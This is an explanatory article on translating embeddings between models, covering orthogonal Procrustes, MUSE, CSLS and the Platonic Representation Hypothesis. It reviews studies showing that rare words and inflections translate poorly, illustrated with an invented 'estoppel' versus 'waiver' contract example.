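# Why embedding translation fails on rare words, abstract concepts and mismatched training corpora

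## How vectors from one model are translated into another's

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that an AI model uses to represent a word or a text. Words with similar meanings get similar vectors, so the closeness of two vectors measures how alike the words are. But two models trained separately produce quite different vectors for the same word. Embedding translation converts one model's vector into the vector that another model would give the same word or text. Researchers first developed it to build dictionaries between human languages.

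Suppose two companies negotiate a contract through software agents, each running on a different language model. The draft contains the word "estoppel", which refers to the legal rule that stops a party from going back on a position the other side has relied on. Before signing, the companies need to know whether the word means the same thing in both models. Matching definitions from the agents would not settle this, because two models can reproduce the same dictionary sentence and still differ in which words and cases they treat as similar. Comparing the models' vectors would test this more directly, if both sets of vectors used the same coordinate system.

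Systems that exchange vectors instead of text also face mismatches between internal representations. *StateBridge* (2026) deals with language-model agents that pass each other hidden states, the vectors inside a network. A hidden state passed unchanged has the right number of coordinates for the receiving model but the wrong geometry, so its meaning is lost. *Latent Space Alignment for AI-Native MIMO Semantic Communications* (2025) addresses a similar mismatch between wireless devices.

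### Static word embeddings and text encoders

Static word embeddings, the older kind, give each word one fixed vector. Algorithms such as word2vec, GloVe and fastText learn these vectors from the words that occur near each word in a large body of text, because words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. One standard version of word2vec in effect compresses a table of how much more often each word and context occur together than chance would predict. A static embedding is therefore a summary of counts, and a word that occurs ten times in the training text has a vector fitted to ten contexts. A word with several meanings gets a single vector that blends them.

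A text encoder is a neural network that gives a vector to a whole sentence or document. Formally it is a function $f$ that maps an input $x$ to a vector $f(x)$ with $d$ coordinates, and $d = 768$ is a common size. For both kinds of embedding the usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

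The individual coordinates of an embedding have no fixed meaning. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Embedding Models Meet* that the quantity minimised in training usually depends only on distances or dot products between vectors, and rotating or reflecting the whole space changes neither. If $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix (one that rotates or reflects without stretching), then $(Qu)^\top(Qv) = u^\top v$ for any two vectors. A model and a rotated copy of it therefore do equally well in training, so the seventeenth coordinate in one model may be unrelated to the seventeenth in another. *DuoJEPA* (2026), a paper on image and text encoders, cautions that some layers inside a network are tied to particular axes, so it remains a hypothesis that two training runs end in arbitrary orientations.

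Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, ran the same texts through two encoders, one built on T5 and the other on BERT, and compared the vectors without translating them. The average cosine similarity was 0.04, about what unrelated vectors would give.

### Translation with seed pairs

If the two spaces differ mainly by a rotation, a modest number of known matching items is enough to find it. These items are the seed pairs. Let the columns of $X$ hold model A's vectors for the seed words and the columns of $Y$ hold model B's vectors for the same words in the same order. The orthogonal Procrustes problem asks for the orthogonal matrix $W$ that brings the first set as close as possible to the second, and it has an exact solution:

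$$W^* = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I} \|WX - Y\|_F = UV^\top, \qquad \text{where } U\Sigma V^\top = \mathrm{SVD}(YX^\top).$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and SVD stands for singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a rotation or reflection, a stretching along the axes ($\Sigma$) and a second rotation or reflection. The computation multiplies $Y$ by the transpose of $X$, decomposes the product and discards the stretching. This works because $W$ preserves lengths, so when the square is expanded, minimising the distance means maximising $\mathrm{tr}(W^\top YX^\top)$, which equals $\mathrm{tr}(Z\Sigma)$ with $Z = V^\top W^\top U$. $Z$ is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the trace is largest when $Z$ is the identity, which gives $W = UV^\top$. To translate any other word, one multiplies its vector by $W^*$.

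Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced the approach for languages in 2013, using 5,000 seed words and a linear map that could stretch the space. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) recounts that Mikolov's team saw no improvement from more elaborate networks, and that later researchers got better results by restricting the map to orthogonal matrices. An orthogonal map is also useful for comparing meanings because it preserves the distances and angles between A's word vectors when it maps them into B's space.

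Maystre and colleagues proved a bound on the error of such a map. If the dot products between pairs of items differ between the two models by a root-mean-square amount of at most $\delta$, then after Procrustes the average squared distance between a translated vector and its target is at most $\sqrt{2D}\,\delta$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. For $D = 768$, the factor $\sqrt{2D}$ is about 39. Two unrelated vectors of length 1 are a squared distance of about 2 apart, so the bound is informative only if $\delta$ is below roughly 0.05. Across 21 pairs of real encoders, the measured distances stayed well under the bound.

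The same researchers tested the method on search. They took seven public text encoders, embedded documents with one and queries with another, and fitted $W$ on 10,000 sampled documents. Retrieval across models failed almost completely before alignment and became feasible after it. On two of the three tasks, a stronger query encoder improved retrieval substantially. Fitting $W$ on more than about 10,000 samples improved results little.

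*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists three requirements for Procrustes: equal numbers of dimensions, a linear relation between the spaces, and matching items, either given or inferred. The first is easy to meet, and Maystre and colleagues did so by padding the shorter vectors with zeros. The linear relation is an assumption about the models. Even where it holds overall, the guarantee applies only to the average squared distance between translated vectors and their targets. In a vocabulary of 200,000 words, 2,000 could land no closer to their targets than chance and add only about 0.02 to that average.

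### Finding the nearest word

A translated vector rarely coincides with any vector in B, so the last step is a search. The simplest rule picks the word in B whose vector has the highest cosine with the translated one. This rule has a known defect in high-dimensional spaces, where some vectors, called hubs, are the nearest neighbours of many others, while some are the nearest neighbour of none. The search therefore returns hubs for queries that should match other words, and it never returns a word whose vector is not the nearest neighbour of any query, however good the map is.

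Conneau and colleagues corrected for this with cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS):

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(Wx, y) = 2\cos(Wx, y) - r_T(Wx) - r_S(y).$$

The term $r_T(Wx)$ is the average cosine between the translated vector and its $K$ nearest words in B, and $r_S(y)$ is the average cosine between the candidate $y$ and its $K$ nearest translated words from A. A high $r_S$ lowers a candidate's score, which penalizes hubs, since they are close to many translated words, and favors isolated words. The authors used $K = 10$ and found nearly the same results with 5 and 50.

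Three measures describe how good a translation is. Top-1 accuracy is the share of items whose translated vector lies nearest to a correct target; word-translation papers call it precision at 1. Mean rank is the average position of the correct target when all candidates are sorted by closeness to the translated vector. A perfect mean rank is 1, and a random order among 8,192 candidates gives about 4,096. Mean cosine is the average cosine between translated vectors and their targets. It ignores how close the other candidates are, so a cosine of 0.8 may be enough to identify the correct target when few other vectors are nearby, but not when there are many.

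### Translation without seed pairs

Seed pairs are easy to get when two models share a language, because "tree" in one model can be paired with "tree" in the other. They may not exist for two languages without a dictionary, or for a store of vectors whose texts nobody has. MUSE, a system by Conneau and colleagues, fits the rotation without seed pairs.

It begins with adversarial matching, which uses no known pairs of matching words from A and B and alternates between training a classifier, called the discriminator, and training $W$. The discriminator receives a mixture of B's vectors and A's vectors multiplied by $W$, and learns to predict which side each vector came from. Then $W$ takes a small step in the direction that makes those predictions worse. After each step, a correction, $W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W - \beta(WW^\top)W$ with $\beta = 0.01$, keeps $W$ close to orthogonal. Once the discriminator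 can do little better than guess, the cloud of translated vectors overlaps B's cloud in overall shape.

The system uses this rough $W$ to build its own dictionary. It translates the most frequent words and keeps a pair only if each word is the other's nearest neighbour by CSLS. In the refinement step, these pairs replace the seed pairs in the Procrustes formula. A better $W$ gives a better dictionary, so the cycle can repeat, although Conneau and colleagues usually gained less than one percentage point after the first round.

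They tested the method on static fastText embeddings trained on Wikipedia in each language, with 1,500 test words and 200,000 candidate translations. The figures below are top-1 accuracies, in per cent, for translation from English.

| Method | Spanish | Russian | Esperanto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 seed words, plain nearest neighbour | 77.4 | 47.0 | 22.1 |
| 5,000 seed words, CSLS | 81.4 | 51.7 | 29.3 |
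| No seed pairs, adversarial matching only, plain nearest neighbour | 69.8 | 29.1 | 13.5 |
| No seed pairs, adversarial matching only, CSLS | 75.7 | 37.2 | 18.6 |
| No seed pairs, with refinement, plain nearest neighbour | 79.1 | 37.3 | 20.7 |
| No seed pairs, with refinement, CSLS | 81.7 | 44.0 | 28.2 |

With refinement and CSLS together, the system without seed pairs matches the supervised one for Spanish but scores almost eight points lower for Russian. The low Esperanto scores are partly due to the test dictionary, which doesn't account for words having several meanings. Success also depends on luck in the adversarial stage. *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?* (Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard, 2018) describes MUSE as highly unstable and cites accuracies for English and Greek between 0% and 45%, depending only on how the run was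 initialised.

Researchers have since extended this approach beyond static embeddings. Jha and colleagues built vec2vec, a neural network that translates between text encoders without paired examples. In *mini-vec2vec*, Dar (2025) replaced that network with a linear map, learned by tentatively matching vectors, fitting the map to those matches and refining it iteratively. Dar reported equal or better alignment with far less computation.

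MUSE relies almost entirely on frequent words to fit its map. The discriminator receives only the 50,000 most frequent words, because rarer ones made the results slightly worse. The dictionary MUSE builds for itself starts from the most frequent words, and the criterion for choosing the best run uses the top 10,000. Conneau and colleagues explain that training updates a rare word's vector less often, and that a rare word is more likely to appear in different contexts in each corpus, which makes it harder to align. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, likewise note that refinement needs frequent words as reliable anchors. So a term like "estoppel" has little or no influence on the map, and its translation is extrapolated from common words. The extrapolation is sound to the extent that one rotation fits the whole vocabulary.

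### The assumption of similar shape

Two embedding spaces, A and B, are approximately isomorphic if they arrange the same items in nearly the same pattern of distances. A stricter definition, from graph theory, uses two graphs, one linking each word to its nearest neighbours in A and the other doing the same in B. The graphs are isomorphic if replacing every word with its counterpart turns one exactly into the other, and approximately isomorphic if this works after removing a small set of words. The usual argument for expecting approximate isomorphism is that people use different languages to talk about similar things in similar contexts, so the statistics of their texts should be similar. Søgaard and colleagues tested this assumption on real embeddings and concluded that it does not hold in general.

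Translation with seed pairs relies only on the assumption that some rotation fits. Without seed pairs, the cloud of vectors must also be irregular enough to identify the right rotation, since a perfectly round cloud would match itself in any orientation. The approximate version of the assumption allows a small set of exceptions but doesn't limit which words they are, so two models could satisfy it even if the exceptions were exactly the legal terms in a contract.

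*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader and more recent form of the assumption, that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different media, converge towards one shared statistical model of reality. The paper describes a model by its kernel, the table of similarities $\langle f(x_i), f(x_j)\rangle$ between all pairs of items, and compares two models by how much the sets of nearest neighbours from their kernels overlap. By this measure, language models that predict text better also agree more with vision models. Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, and that large networks are more likely to find them. If they are right, translation should get easier as models improve, and this convergence may be why it can work without paired examples. However,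 agreement between language and vision reached only 0.16 on a scale whose maximum is 1. They also grant that no picture conveys a thought such as "I believe in the freedom of speech", so abstract concepts need a more refined version of the hypothesis.

Later work disputes what kind of agreement between models grows with their size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that similarity scores rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. They shuffled the pairing of items to find the score expected by chance, and corrected for it. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Models still agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) lists Procrustes distance among the measures whose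 trend with model size largely vanished.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the agreement on neighbours is fine-grained. When they compared images with captions, the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million, while the overlap between models of the same medium held steady. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that both results come partly from how they were measured, and that global convergence remains an open question. Most of this evidence compares vision with language and bears only indirectly on two text models. The difference between neighbours and distances still matters for translation, because a rotation preserves every distance exactly. If two spaces agree only on neighbours, there may be no rotation that maps each word onto its counterpart.

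### A worked example: "estoppel"

An invented example in two dimensions shows how translation can fail for a single word even when the map is perfect. All vectors have length 1, so an angle describes each one. Model B's vectors are model A's rotated by 90 degrees, except the vector for "estoppel". That word was rare in B's training text, and its vector ended up at 100 degrees instead of 135, where the rotation would put it. The vector for "waiver", the voluntary giving up of a right, is nearby.

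| Word | Angle in A | After rotation by 90° | Angle in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| contract | 0° | 90° | 90° |
| tree | 120° | 210° | 210° |
| waiver | 35° | 125° | 125° |
| estoppel | 45° | 135° | 100° |

Without translation, the two models' vectors can't be usefully compared. A's "tree", for example, lies 5 degrees from B's "waiver". With "contract" and "tree" as seed pairs, the Procrustes formula recovers the 90-degree rotation exactly. When "contract", "tree" and "estoppel" are then used as queries, the first two land on their targets. "Estoppel" lands at 135 degrees, which is 35 degrees from the correct word (a cosine of 0.82) but only 10 degrees from "waiver" (0.98), so the search returns "waiver". Top-1 accuracy is therefore 2/3. The correct word for "estoppel" ranks second, so the mean rank is 4/3. The mean cosine between the translated queries and their correct words is 0.94, which is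 high even though one of the three translations is wrong.

CSLS does not correct this translation. With $K = 1$, "waiver" scores −0.02, above the correct word, "estoppel", at −0.33. CSLS lowers the scores of candidates that are close to many vectors, but the problem here is that the vector for "estoppel" is in the wrong place.

The consequences of the error depend on how the two companies use the translation. If one agent sends the vector and the other acts on it, the second agent will proceed as though the contract referred to waiver. If the companies only want to know whether the models represent "estoppel" the same way, the mismatch correctly shows that they don't, but it doesn't show whether B has learned a different legal usage or had too few examples to learn from.

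Using "estoppel" as a third seed pair would make the translation worse. The best-fitting rotation would drop from 90 to about 78.5 degrees, so "contract" and "tree" would miss their targets by 11.5 degrees each, and "estoppel" would land at 123.5 degrees, closer to "waiver" than before. No orthogonal map can fit all three pairs, because the angle between "contract" and "estoppel" is 45 degrees in A and 10 degrees in B.

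## Rare word forms in forty bilingual dictionaries

To find out how often rare words end up in the wrong place, as in the hypothetical "estoppel" example, researchers group the words in a bilingual dictionary by frequency, translate their vectors and count the correct answers in each group. In *Don't Forget the Long Tail!* (2019), Czarnowska, Ruder and colleagues did this with 40 dictionaries covering ten languages. Between Catalan and Portuguese, which are closely related, top-1 accuracy was 83% for the 10,000 most frequent words and 40% for words ranked between 200,000 and 300,000.

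Many of the rare words in these dictionaries are rare forms of ordinary words. A translator who knows the Spanish verb *hablar* (to speak) can translate *hablaremos* (we will speak) even after seeing it only a few times. But the static vector for *hablaremos* is learned from far fewer contexts than the one for *hablar*. Czarnowska and colleagues asked whether a map between two embedding spaces could still translate such forms.

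### Building and testing the dictionaries

The researchers combined two public resources. WordNet groups words with the same meaning across languages, and UniMorph lists the inflected forms of each word with grammatical labels such as "dative singular". They first paired base forms, or lemmas, that share a meaning in WordNet, then paired those lemmas' inflected forms that have the same label. For example, this method pairs the Polish for "seas" in the instrumental case, *morzami*, with the Czech *moři*.

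The 40 dictionaries cover five Slavic languages (Polish, Czech, Russian, Slovak and Ukrainian) and five Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Catalan). Each family has ten language pairs, with a dictionary for each direction. The smallest pair, Slovak and Ukrainian, has 3,434 entries and the largest, French and Italian, has 705,800. Related languages were chosen because their forms correspond closely, so a method that fails on them would almost certainly fail on unrelated languages.

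Czarnowska and colleagues used fastText embeddings trained on Wikipedia. They tested three methods that fit an orthogonal map from seed pairs, and found the same general trends with all three. Their main figures come from the best method, which Ruder, Cotterell and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Discriminative Latent-Variable Model for Bilingual Lexicon Induction*. It alternates between pairing words and solving the Procrustes problem, and it pairs each word with at most one word in the other language, which reduces the number of hubs. Czarnowska and colleagues fitted the maps on the 200,000 most frequent words of each language, but searched the whole target vocabulary for translations.

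Each test dictionary was divided into nine bins by the frequency rank of the source word. Accuracy fell sharply for infrequent forms in all the language pairs. The tests also included forms that never occur in the training text, whose vectors fastText can build by adding up the vectors of their letter sequences. Including these forms lowered French–Spanish accuracy from 47.8% to 26.7%. If accuracy on the known forms was unchanged, only about 8% of the unseen forms were translated correctly.

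### Rare words, rare forms and the choice among forms

A word form can be rare because the word itself is rare, or because it is an unusual form of a common word. To separate these causes, Czarnowska and colleagues first compared grammatical categories. The table shows some of their French–Spanish results, with accuracy measured on forms that occur in the training text.

| French form | Accuracy (%) | Share of forms in the top 10,000 (%) | Share absent from the training text (%) |
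|---|---|---|---|
| Singular noun | 56.7 | 45 | 2 |
| Infinitive | 50.6 | 35 | 2 |
| Third-person singular conditional | 41.0 | 0 | 23 |
| Third-person plural future | 34.7 | 0 | 27 |
| Second-person plural imperative | 1.5 | 3 | 25 |

The plural imperative, used for commands, has the lowest accuracy. Commands are rare in an encyclopaedia, but the French form is also ambiguous, since *parlez* means both "speak!" (*hablad* in Spanish) and "you speak" (*habláis*). The single vector for *parlez* can have only one nearest neighbour, and if that is *habláis*, the imperative counts as an error. The 1.5% accuracy between French and Spanish therefore probably overstates the effect of rarity. Between Polish and Czech, accuracy on the plural imperative was 11.1%.

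The next comparison held the grammatical category fixed and varied how common the word was. It compared words whose most frequent form ranks in the top 20,000 with words whose most frequent form ranks below 60,000. Translation was generally worse for the rarer words. Some forms of even the most common words were difficult to translate, including imperatives and, in the Slavic languages, dative singular nouns.

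The last experiment limited the candidates to the forms of the correct target word, leaving only the choice of form. Compared with the unrestricted search, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 78.0% for French–Spanish and from 42.0% to 80.6% for Polish–Czech. This removed more than half of the errors in each pair, so choosing the wrong word was a bigger problem than choosing the wrong form. For some frequent Polish–Czech categories, such as accusative singular adjectives, the choice of form was 100% correct even when the word was rare. Performance was poor on infrequent categories.

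For a contract, the wrong word is usually the more serious error. Ruder and colleagues give examples from a German–English translation test on which their method was 39% accurate. The vector for *Eurokraten* (eurocrats) landed nearest to "eurosceptics", *Umverteilungen* (redistributions) nearest to "reforms", and *Reserviertheit* (aloofness) nearest to "antipathy". They picked examples on which two methods disagreed, so the sample is not representative. But as in the invented case of "estoppel" and "waiver", the translated vector reaches the right subject area and then matches the wrong word.

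### Why standard tests missed the problem

Conneau and colleagues measured their 81.7% accuracy for English–Spanish on the test dictionaries they released with MUSE, which became the standard benchmark. Czarnowska and colleagues examined twelve of these dictionaries, for pairs of Romance languages, and found that most of the words are among the 10,000 most common in their language. The dictionaries also contain few inflected forms. On average, they include only 3% of each verb's possible forms, compared with 67% in the new dictionaries.

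About 20% of the MUSE test words (299 of 1,500) share a lemma with a word in the training dictionary. For example, the French–Spanish test includes *perdent* (they lose), and the training dictionary contains another form of *perdre* (to lose), which gives the method information about the answer. Czarnowska and colleagues avoided this by keeping all forms of a word in the same part of the data. Laville, Morin and Langlais (2022), in *About Evaluating Bilingual Lexicon Induction*, disagree that the overlap is a fault, because human translators also work out unfamiliar forms from the base form they know.

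Names are another problem. *Lost in Evaluation* (2019) reports a very high number of proper nouns in the MUSE test sets, and removing them changed the ranking of five leading systems. Laville and colleagues found that the two words are identical in 31% of the pairs in a selection of MUSE dictionaries, and in almost half of the German–French pairs. In the samples of identical pairs they inspected, only 5 or 6% were genuine shared words such as "terminal". Most of the others were names or doubtful entries, including English words in both columns.

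Laville and colleagues also ran one mapping method on both kinds of dictionary. Its top-1 accuracy for Spanish–French was 84.6% on MUSE and 57.6% on Czarnowska's dictionary, and for Italian–Spanish it was 87.1% and 55.9%. Rare inflections probably account for little of this gap, because they recommend testing only lemmas and their test lists were short, with between 1,173 and 2,273 source words. They also criticise Czarnowska's dictionaries for including obsolete forms and too many translations, such as 21 Italian translations for the French verb *abandonner*. But the extra translations can't explain the drop, because they make it easier to score well on top-1 accuracy.

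### Tests with three frequency bands

Other tests seem to contradict these results. *Overview of the Fourth BUCC Shared Task* (Rapp, Zweigenbaum and Sharoff, 2020) describes a 2020 competition at the workshop on Building and Using Comparable Corpora (BUCC). The organisers divided MUSE dictionaries into three frequency bands. For most languages, the high band covered the 5,000 most frequent source words in the dictionary, the middle band ranks 5,001 to 20,000, and the low band ranks 20,001 to 50,000. Each test band contained 2,000 words. Systems were scored by F1, which combines the share of proposed translations that are correct with the share of correct translations found. The table shows results from a team at the University of Nantes, except for the two Chinese rows, which come from Sida Wang's system.

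| Direction | High band | Middle band | Low band |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–French | 69.8 | 77.8 | 83.8 |
| English–Spanish | 59.6 | 59.9 | 72.1 |
| French–English | 59.6 | 55.7 | 39.8 |
| English–Russian | 41.3 | 29.4 | 22.0 |
| Russian–English | 53.7 | 45.5 | 20.8 |
| English–Chinese | 40.0 | 32.7 | 85.2 |
| Chinese–English | 44.5 | 38.8 | 25.6 |

Rapp and colleagues take the rising scores as a sign that the methods cope well with sparse data. The English–Chinese result suggests another explanation, which is matching by spelling. For almost all the words in its low band, the listed translation is the identical string, and Wang's system started from identical strings. The Nantes team also matched words by spelling. That helps with names between German and French, but much less between English and Russian, which use different alphabets. English–Russian scores fall steeply. Spelling can't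 be the whole explanation, since French–English scores fall too.

A plain vector map's accuracy varies less with word frequency on the same kind of dictionary. In *Combining Static Word Embeddings and Contextual Representations for Bilingual Lexicon Induction*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2021) measured top-1 accuracy for a map fitted with seed pairs. From English to German, it was 67.9% in the high-frequency band, 68.9% in the middle band and 70.6% in the low band, so accuracy does not always fall as words get rarer. However, these bands come from MUSE, which has many names and few inflected forms, and even the low band stops at rank 50,000 of the dictionary. We can therefore infer little from this result about the much rarer forms that Czarnowska and colleagues tested.

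### Attempts to improve the translation of rare words

One remedy is to use the letters inside a word, because an ending such as *-ing* shows its grammatical form. But FastText already does this, and the fall from 83% to 40% still occurred. Letter sequences did help with choosing the right form in Slavic languages. When the candidates were limited to forms of the correct word, including unseen forms lowered Polish–Czech accuracy only from 80.6% to 75.3%, while French–Spanish accuracy fell from 78.0% to 47.9%. Czarnowska and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because the Romance dictionaries contain many verbs, which often have more than 60 forms each.

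They also tried a grammatical constraint that let the method, while building its own dictionary, pair only words with the same grammatical label. This raised ordinary accuracy by 2.4 percentage points for French–Spanish and Polish–Czech, and by about one point for Italian–Spanish. It lowered accuracy by 7.3 points for Ukrainian–Russian and 4.6 for Russian–Slovak. The gains are small compared with the 43-point difference between common and rare words in Catalan–Portuguese.

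Ruder and colleagues instead excluded rare words from the pairing step, keeping only the 40,000 most frequent words in each language. This raised English–Hindi accuracy from 10.5% to 31.8%. But like MUSE, their method then extrapolates the translations of rare words from common ones.

Zhang and colleagues added contextual vectors, which a neural network computes for a word in a particular sentence. They averaged each word's vectors over ten sentences and trained a small network to turn that average into a correction to the word's mapped static vector. They also added the similarity between the contextual vectors to the final score. Accuracy rose by about three points on average. Without seed pairs, the gain was larger in the low band, where English–French accuracy rose from 78.5% to 87.0%, than in the high band, where it rose from 79.0% to 80.5%. With seed pairs, the low-band gains were only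 about two to four points.

The contextual vectors in this test came from mBART, a single network trained on several languages together. Some of the low-band gain may therefore come from names, which that network receives in the same form in both languages. Two companies with separately trained models would have no such shared network.

*Bilingual Lexicon Induction via Unsupervised Bitext Construction and Word Alignment* (2021) describes an alternative to vector mapping that finds or generates pairs of translated sentences and then works out which words correspond. It outperformed vector mapping on the BUCC dictionaries, and its lead was larger for low-frequency words. Sentences evidently contain information about rare words that rotating static vectors does not use.

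### Large language models and rare words in English

Research on large language models has approached rare words differently, because these models write out a translation directly. The *ChiKhaPo* (2025) benchmark includes prompts for translating single words. *SLoW* (2025) selects dictionary entries for low-frequency words to help a model translate. It estimates word frequency from web resources, since most developers do not publish their training data. *Adam's Law* (2026) reports that models were more accurate on the high-frequency part of a test set than on the low-frequency part. This suggests that frequency still matters for large models, but the result concerns the frequency of whole texts, and the paper does not report accuracy for single rare words.

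Czarnowska's results apply only partly to rare concepts in English. English words have few forms, and a noun like "estoppel" has at most two, so the failures on unusual inflections mostly don't arise. Søgaard and colleagues found a weaker frequency effect for English–Spanish than for English paired with Hungarian, a heavily inflected language. Czarnowska also found that words whose forms are all rare were translated less accurately, which is more relevant here. The perfect scores on some forms of rare words are less reassuring than they look, because that experiment supplied the correct word and tested only the choice of ending.

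Rarity alone doesn't have to make a translation fail. Denisová and Rychlý (2025), in *Evaluating Bilingual Lexicon Induction without Lexical Data*, trained two fastText models on the same Czech Wikipedia text, with different random starting values. They disguised the words in one model by inserting an "x" before every letter, and fitted a map between the two models. With 100 or more dimensions, most methods translated almost every word correctly. They tested one method by word frequency, and its accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most frequent fifth of the words and the least frequent fifth, whose words each occurred between 6 and 712 times.

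Czech is highly inflected, so this test should have been hard if rare forms were a problem in themselves. But both models learned each rare word from the same sentences, so a few misleading contexts would have distorted both vectors in the same way. For Czarnowska's dictionaries, the two models learned from different texts, and the few contexts for a rare word could differ between them. Two English models trained on the same contracts might therefore agree closely on "estoppel" even if it appeared only ten times, while two trained on different contracts might not.

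## Word frequency and agreement between current language models

The dictionary tests used static embeddings, mostly across languages, and many of their rare words were unusual inflections. A more relevant test for a term like "estoppel" compares current models on English words of different frequencies. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) made this comparison with text encoders and large language models, and found that the models agree more on frequent words than on rare ones. The paper attributes the difference to noise, meaning that a model trained on few examples of a word gives it a less accurate vector.

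### How the study measured agreement

The six language models are a smaller and a larger version of each of Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and have 1 to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The six text encoders come from the BGE, F2LLM and Nomic Embed families, two from each, and have 0.11 to 4 billion parameters. The amount of training text ranges from 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for one Nomic encoder to 36 trillion for the Qwen3 and F2LLM models.

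An encoder gives a word one vector, but a language model computes a vector for every token at every layer. Bangachev and colleagues took the vectors from the middle layer, averaged them over the word's tokens and scaled the result to length 1. Using the middle layer may understate how well two language models agree. On image captions, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that two language models often agree most in later layers, while a language model and an encoder agree mainly in early to intermediate ones.

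The words came from *wordfreq*, a public frequency list that Speer describes as a snapshot of usage up to about 2021, based on many sources. An earlier release, ConceptNet's *wordfreq 1.5*, could rank nearly 400,000 English words.

Bangachev and colleagues sorted the words by frequency and compared the models on 500 words at a time, moving down the list in steps of 250. For each word, they found its ten nearest neighbours among the other 499 in each model and counted how many the two models shared. If six of the ten neighbours of "estoppel" are the same in both models, the overlap is 0.6. Two unrelated models would share about 0.2 neighbours per word, an overlap of 0.02. Since every group has 500 words, this chance level is the same for common and rare words.

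Overlap was consistently higher for groups with a higher average frequency. For each pair of models, the researchers fitted a straight line to overlap plotted against $f^{-1/2}$, where $f$ is the group's average frequency. The slopes were consistently negative and the lines fitted well. The paper shows the size of the effect only in graphs and gives no overall figure for the number of shared neighbours lost.

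The pattern doesn't depend much on the measure. Between encoders and language models, seven of the eight measures of agreement gave a nearly straight line, and the exception compares only ten dimensions of each space. The trend was somewhat weaker between two encoders or two language models, but still strong for the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours.

### Signal, bias and noise

The explanation for these results starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model's vector for an item is approximately a sum of vectors for the item's attributes. Bangachev and colleagues write the vector for an item $X$ as

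$$f_\theta(X) = A(\theta,f)\,\bigl(Z(X)\odot M(X,\theta,f)\bigr) + \eta_{X,\theta,f},$$

where $f$ is now the model's architecture and $\theta$ its trained parameters.

- $Z(X)$ is the signal, a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes the item has. For "estoppel", the ones might stand for "legal term", "concerns promises" and "prevents a claim". It depends only on the item, so it is the same for every model.
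- $M$ is the weight the model gives each attribute of the item, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. $A$ is a matrix with one column per attribute, which gives that attribute's direction in the model's space. $M$ and $A$ depend on the architecture and training, and together they make up the bias.
- $\eta$ is the noise, the error that remains because the model has not learned the item well enough.

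If two models differed only by a rotation of $A$, the Procrustes method would translate every word perfectly. Differences in $M$ can prevent this, because a rotation can't change how much each attribute counts in a particular word. Noise affects each word separately, so a map fitted to other words can't correct it.

If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are a model's vectors for two items, the formula also splits their similarity into three parts:

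$$v_1^\top v_2 = \underbrace{\sum_{i\ \text{shared}} M_{1i}M_{2i}}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i\neq j} M_{1i}M_{2j}\,A_i^\top A_j}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{v_1^\top \eta_2 + v_2^\top \eta_1 - \eta_1^\top \eta_2}_{\text{noise}}$$

The signal part adds up the attributes that the items share. The bias part sums over pairs of different attributes, one from each item, and would be zero if the directions for different attributes were at right angles. The noise part contains three products. The items' vectors have length 1, so if neither noise vector is longer than $\epsilon \leq 1$, the noise part is at most $3\epsilon$.

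When bias and noise are small, two items are close if they share enough attributes. Different models should then find similar neighbours, even if they weight the attributes differently and so disagree on exact distances. This fits the finding by Gröger and colleagues that correcting for chance reduces agreement on neighbours less than agreement on overall geometry. However, *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports stronger agreement globally than locally.

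Bangachev and colleagues tested for a shared signal by training sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each vector as a combination of a few features out of thousands. For text models, they allowed 32 active features out of 16,384. These features usually agreed more across models than the original vectors did, especially between a text model and an image model. The gain was small or absent where agreement was already high, as between two language models.

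The theory is less precise about how similar two particular words will be. It assumes that the weights in $M$ stay within fixed limits, but these limits are wide. On image captions, the 95th percentile of the weights was between 8 and 18 times the 5th percentile for the twelve text models. The signal part multiplies two weights, so one shared attribute can contribute over 60 times as much to the similarity as another. The formula explains why noise lowers agreement, but it doesn't predict the overlap for a given word.

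### Why rarer words have more noise

The relation to frequency comes from elementary statistics. Suppose that each occurrence of a word gives an estimate of its correct vector with a random error of typical size $\sigma$, and that the errors are independent. The variance of the average of $n$ estimates is $n\sigma^2/n^2 = \sigma^2/n$, so its typical error is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A word with relative frequency $p$ occurs about $n = pN$ times in a text of $N$ words, which gives

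$$\text{noise} \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{pN}}.$$

A word that is 100 times rarer therefore has about ten times the noise, and halving the noise takes four times as many examples. The PyPI page for the Python package wordfreq lists "cafe" at 12.9 occurrences per million English words and "café" at 3.4. By this formula, the accented spelling should have about twice the noise.

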